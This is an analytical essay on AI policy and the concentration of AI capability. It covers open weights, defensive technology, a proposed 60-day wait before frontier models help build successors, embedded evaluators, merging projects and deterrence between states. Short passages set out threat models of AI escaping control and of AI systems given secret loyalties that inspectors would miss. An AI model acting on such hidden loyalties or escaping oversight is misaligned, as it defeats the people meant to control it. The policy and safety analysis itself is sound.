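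Open weights are unlikely to help a trailing developer overtake the leader. Most Chinese developers give away their best models, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Running a model also takes chips. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so it could run about 16 times as many copies of the same model. A leader may also choose not to publish its best research model.

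Attackers can also download open weights and train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model after discovering what it can do. Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Whether that is enough depends on who searches for those weaknesses first and how thoroughly.

Suppose a program has twenty flaws and a model has a 90% chance of finding each. A defender who runs the model first and fixes everything it finds will leave about two flaws. If the model always misses the same flaws, an attacker using the same model will find nothing. If its misses vary randomly between searches, the attacker has about an 85% chance of finding at least one open flaw, but a second search by the defender cuts this to about 17%. A developer can make a release much safer by giving defenders the model some weeks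 earlier. This works less well for biological weapons, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system in a few weeks.

### Defensive technology

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a programme called d/acc to change the balance between attack and defence. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defence, decentralisation or democracy, among other things. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include cleaner indoor air, earlier detection of epidemics, software that a computer can prove secure, and tools that help readers judge disputed claims.

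This approach doesn't require the leader's cooperation. A large lead in hacking is worth much less if important software has no flaws left to find. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly want the United States to accelerate technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruptions caused by AI. They argue that this would be worth doing even if automated AI research never became dangerous.

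But somebody has to pay for the defences and install them, and hospitals and power companies can take years to replace their equipment. A leader whose abilities doubled every month could find new ways to attack before they had finished. Some of the tools would also help attackers, since a program that finds flaws for a company to fix will find the same flaws for a thief.

Buterin accepted in a 2025 essay that defences might not arrive in time. As a fallback, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. One approval would cover every chip, so the three bodies could stop everyone but could not favour a particular company or country. This central control is at odds with a programme for decentralisation, but it would be hard to use to concentrate capability.

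### A speed limit for the frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

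They asked the government because a company that slows down alone mostly hurts itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez points out that every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

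In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. Regulators could block training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. Developers would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones.

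The wait slows progress by making research depend on slightly older models. If AI's usefulness for research doubles once a year, a model that is two months older is about 89% as useful as the newest one, so the rule slows research only a little. If it doubles every month, the older model is only a quarter as useful. The wait therefore has a stronger effect when progress is faster, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In the growth equation for software efficiency, a fixed wait also prevents the accelerating case from reaching infinite efficiency, because research always depends on AI from one waiting period earlier. Progress could still accelerate, though less sharply.

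Two groups have estimated how much time this would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
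|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The estimates agree quite well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so any mistakes in it would affect both. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is so modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

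A four-month wait is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wanted. His proposed agency could lengthen it, and Lifland would like it to. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

### The wait compared with the lag of followers

A four-month delay matters a great deal to a single company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The leader could lose its whole lead if it alone observed a 60-day wait. If every American developer observed it, their order need not change, and the main drawback would be a smaller lead over Chinese developers.

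ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about seven months on public models, and perhaps two more if unreleased models are included. Even if Chinese developers kept their present pace, a four-month American delay would leave the Americans about five months ahead. In practice, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because following the Americans saves them effort. They train on American models' answers, copy methods that others have paid to test, and buy datasets after the price has dropped. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

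These figures suggest that America could wait as long as proposed without an agreement with China and still keep its lead, but not that it could wait many years. A two-year slowdown would exceed even the larger estimate of the lead, which is why Lifland thinks an international deal is probably necessary. The dispute over China is therefore partly about how long alignment will take.

The wait might also shorten the lead between American companies, depending on how Congress worded the requirement. If it applied only to models that surpassed every other developer's, only the leader would have to wait. If it applied whenever a company surpassed its own previous best, every company would have to wait, and the lead in time would stay roughly the same. The gap in capability would still be smaller, because capability would be growing more slowly.

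The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to add a condition that would help followers more. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has been using it for 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: a company that can't stop customers from misusing a model certainly shouldn't trust it with the riskier job of improving AI.

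Patel's rule would also reduce the gap between public and secret models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's data to measure this gap at Anthropic. It averaged about five points on the capabilities index from late February to late September 2026, which is about four months of progress at the old rate of 14 points a year, or a little over two months at the faster rate METR estimated.

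Forced releases would also help Chinese developers by giving them newer models to learn from. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held models back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between the countries might hardly change. A rule that prevents one American company from getting far ahead in secret may therefore make it harder for America to stay ahead, and lawmakers would have to decide which kind of concentration worries them more.

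### Regulatory capture and antitrust law

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would itself concentrate power. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the companies that can afford large legal teams to write the rules and shut out everyone else. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

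Amodei proposes laws that only frontier companies would have to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so a small start-up could ignore them. But the start-up would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders, and it would know less than they did about dealing with regulators. Fist and colleagues require that any policy avoid creating an apparatus that somebody could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

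Some parts of the plan are more open to this than others. The 60-day wait is the same for everyone, and officials have little to decide except whether a model is capable enough for it to apply. They have far more discretion in deciding whether to block a model because its risks are unacceptable, and Amodei has not proposed specific thresholds. Lifland accepts that such decisions will be contested, but would still rather leave them to the government than to companies that profit from the models.

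AI companies could try to agree on a slower pace, but antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should pause similar work too. They warned that such a scheme might break antitrust law.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety. Companies may be afraid to discuss sensible precautions without such exemptions, but if exempted they might use safety meetings to divide the market or keep newcomers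 out. A law that imposed the same wait on every frontier developer would largely avoid this trade-off, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

A rule about internal research is only useful if somebody can check it. Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of capability research for 14 days, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as exempt safety work. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January is also hard to check, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic says the delay freed staff to fix more than 18,000 internal security problems.

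annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to make a waiting period easier to audit. The developer regularly saves a version of the model during training and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change. The clock starts when the auditor receives the hash. Until the wait is over, the developer may test that version for safety and continue training it, but may not use it for other work. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named version to deal with one incident.

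A fingerprint proves when a version existed, but auditors need to see what happens inside the company to check that the developer submitted every version and kept unapproved ones out of use. Amodei proposed in September that frontier developers admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees, much as some banks have supervisors on their premises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced such access for six METR staff. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

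METR now has people inside both companies. If its agreements let it compare what they see, it could notice that one company's AI was far more capable, even if the companies' public models were equally capable.

Assessors are more limited in what they may tell others. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays. A two-month delay would matter a great deal if the lead were three months and growing. Redactions may matter less, because an assessor could publish the size of a lead without explaining what caused it. Outsiders could learn most of what they need to know about concentration from a single score for each company's best internal model, reported on the same index at regular intervals.

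Publishing the score could also make the race worse, because followers who learned they were far behind might cut safety work to catch up. But without the score, they would have to guess, and a company that wrongly believed its rival was far ahead might do the same.

The companies may not give the assessors everything they need. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the promise of employee-like access excellent but thinks both companies have fallen short of it, because they also have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to follow only the letter of the law. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion of the September proposals, refers to METR's position as a "monopoly on trust". If nearly everyone relies on one small organisation, its errors affect them all, and its computers become an attractive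 target for spies.

Developers outside these arrangements can choose their own checks. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a voluntary agreement that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed at the White House in the autumn. The agreement commits frontier developers to working with an independent auditor. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so a developer with something to hide could look for a lenient auditor.

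### Concentrating capability on purpose

Some strategists would accept a large lead and try to ensure that the right actor holds it. A government could merge the leading companies into one project, or a group of allied countries could stay ahead of everyone else together. The leader could then stop for safety tests without being overtaken, and there would be fewer laboratories to protect from spies. Amodei proposed a version of this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from rivals, and later offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He still supports export controls on chips, even as he asks American companies to slow down.

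Whether one project is safer than several depends on the danger. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of producing an AI that escapes control, and one escape is enough for a disaster. The risk is 10% with one project and about 41% with five. Now suppose each project has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to rule the world. With one project, the risk is again 10%. With five equally strong projects, the risk is about 0.9% if a would-be ruler needs to control at least three.

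Merging projects reduces the risk of accidents that any one of them could cause, but it makes a dictatorship easier to establish. In practice, the risks from each project would not be independent. Five racing companies might each be more careless than a single project would be, and a president determined to seize power might be able to take over all five at once.

A dictator with AI soldiers and officials would not depend on people who could refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought warn that an AI project's leaders could train such systems to obey them personally, or give the systems secret loyalties that inspectors would miss. Successful alignment research would not prevent this, since an AI that reliably did what its controller wanted would be very useful to a tyrant. A single project could require several independent bodies to approve its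 most important instructions, but someone would have to make sure that its engineers did not build a way around this requirement.

Amodei also warns of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that uses AI to watch everything anyone does. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes this warning and notes that his worry about China is part of his case for helping the United States. But a democratic government would hold the same surveillance tools if its side won, and no rival could restrain it, though elections might.

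The AI Futures Project's Plan A, released in July 2026, is meant to avoid both a race and a single winner. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan's central element as a joint system of AI regulation between the US and China. The two countries would pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that neither was cheating. This would concentrate control over the speed of development while leaving both countries with their own AI. Semafor's *View* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Alberto reports that Trump responded to the September proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins".

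### Deterrence between states

Rival states might not let a single project win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a competitor approaching dominance would sabotage its work. It could start by hacking the competitor's training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying to dominate. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, although the threat is to stop a rival from building the weapon rather than to retaliate after an attack.

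Such a threat needs no treaty or trust, which is a considerable advantage while the two strongest powers show little interest in slowing down together. It also protects countries that could never build frontier AI but could still damage a data centre. However, it works only if states know roughly how close their rivals are, and satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm. METR had access to Anthropic's internal records, which is more than a foreign intelligence service would usually have, and still would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

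States could easily mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. If each of two states has a 5% chance of making this mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years is about 64%. The victim of a small cyberattack on a training run could restore the model from a backup and continue, so the attacker would be under pressure to do something more destructive. Stronger security adds to this pressure, because the measures that stop a thief from stealing a model's weights would also block the milder kinds of sabotage, leaving missiles as the main alternative.

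Rapid capability gain would leave states less time to make decisions. A state that needed three months to confirm its suspicions about a rival would be too late if that rival could gain a decisive advantage in two, so it might strike on weaker evidence. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which could help each side explain an accident before the other treats it as an attack. But a hotline can't prove that neither side has a secret project. A state could let foreign inspectors see its strongest models, but if it was far ahead, it would be giving its rivals the evidence they needed to attack.
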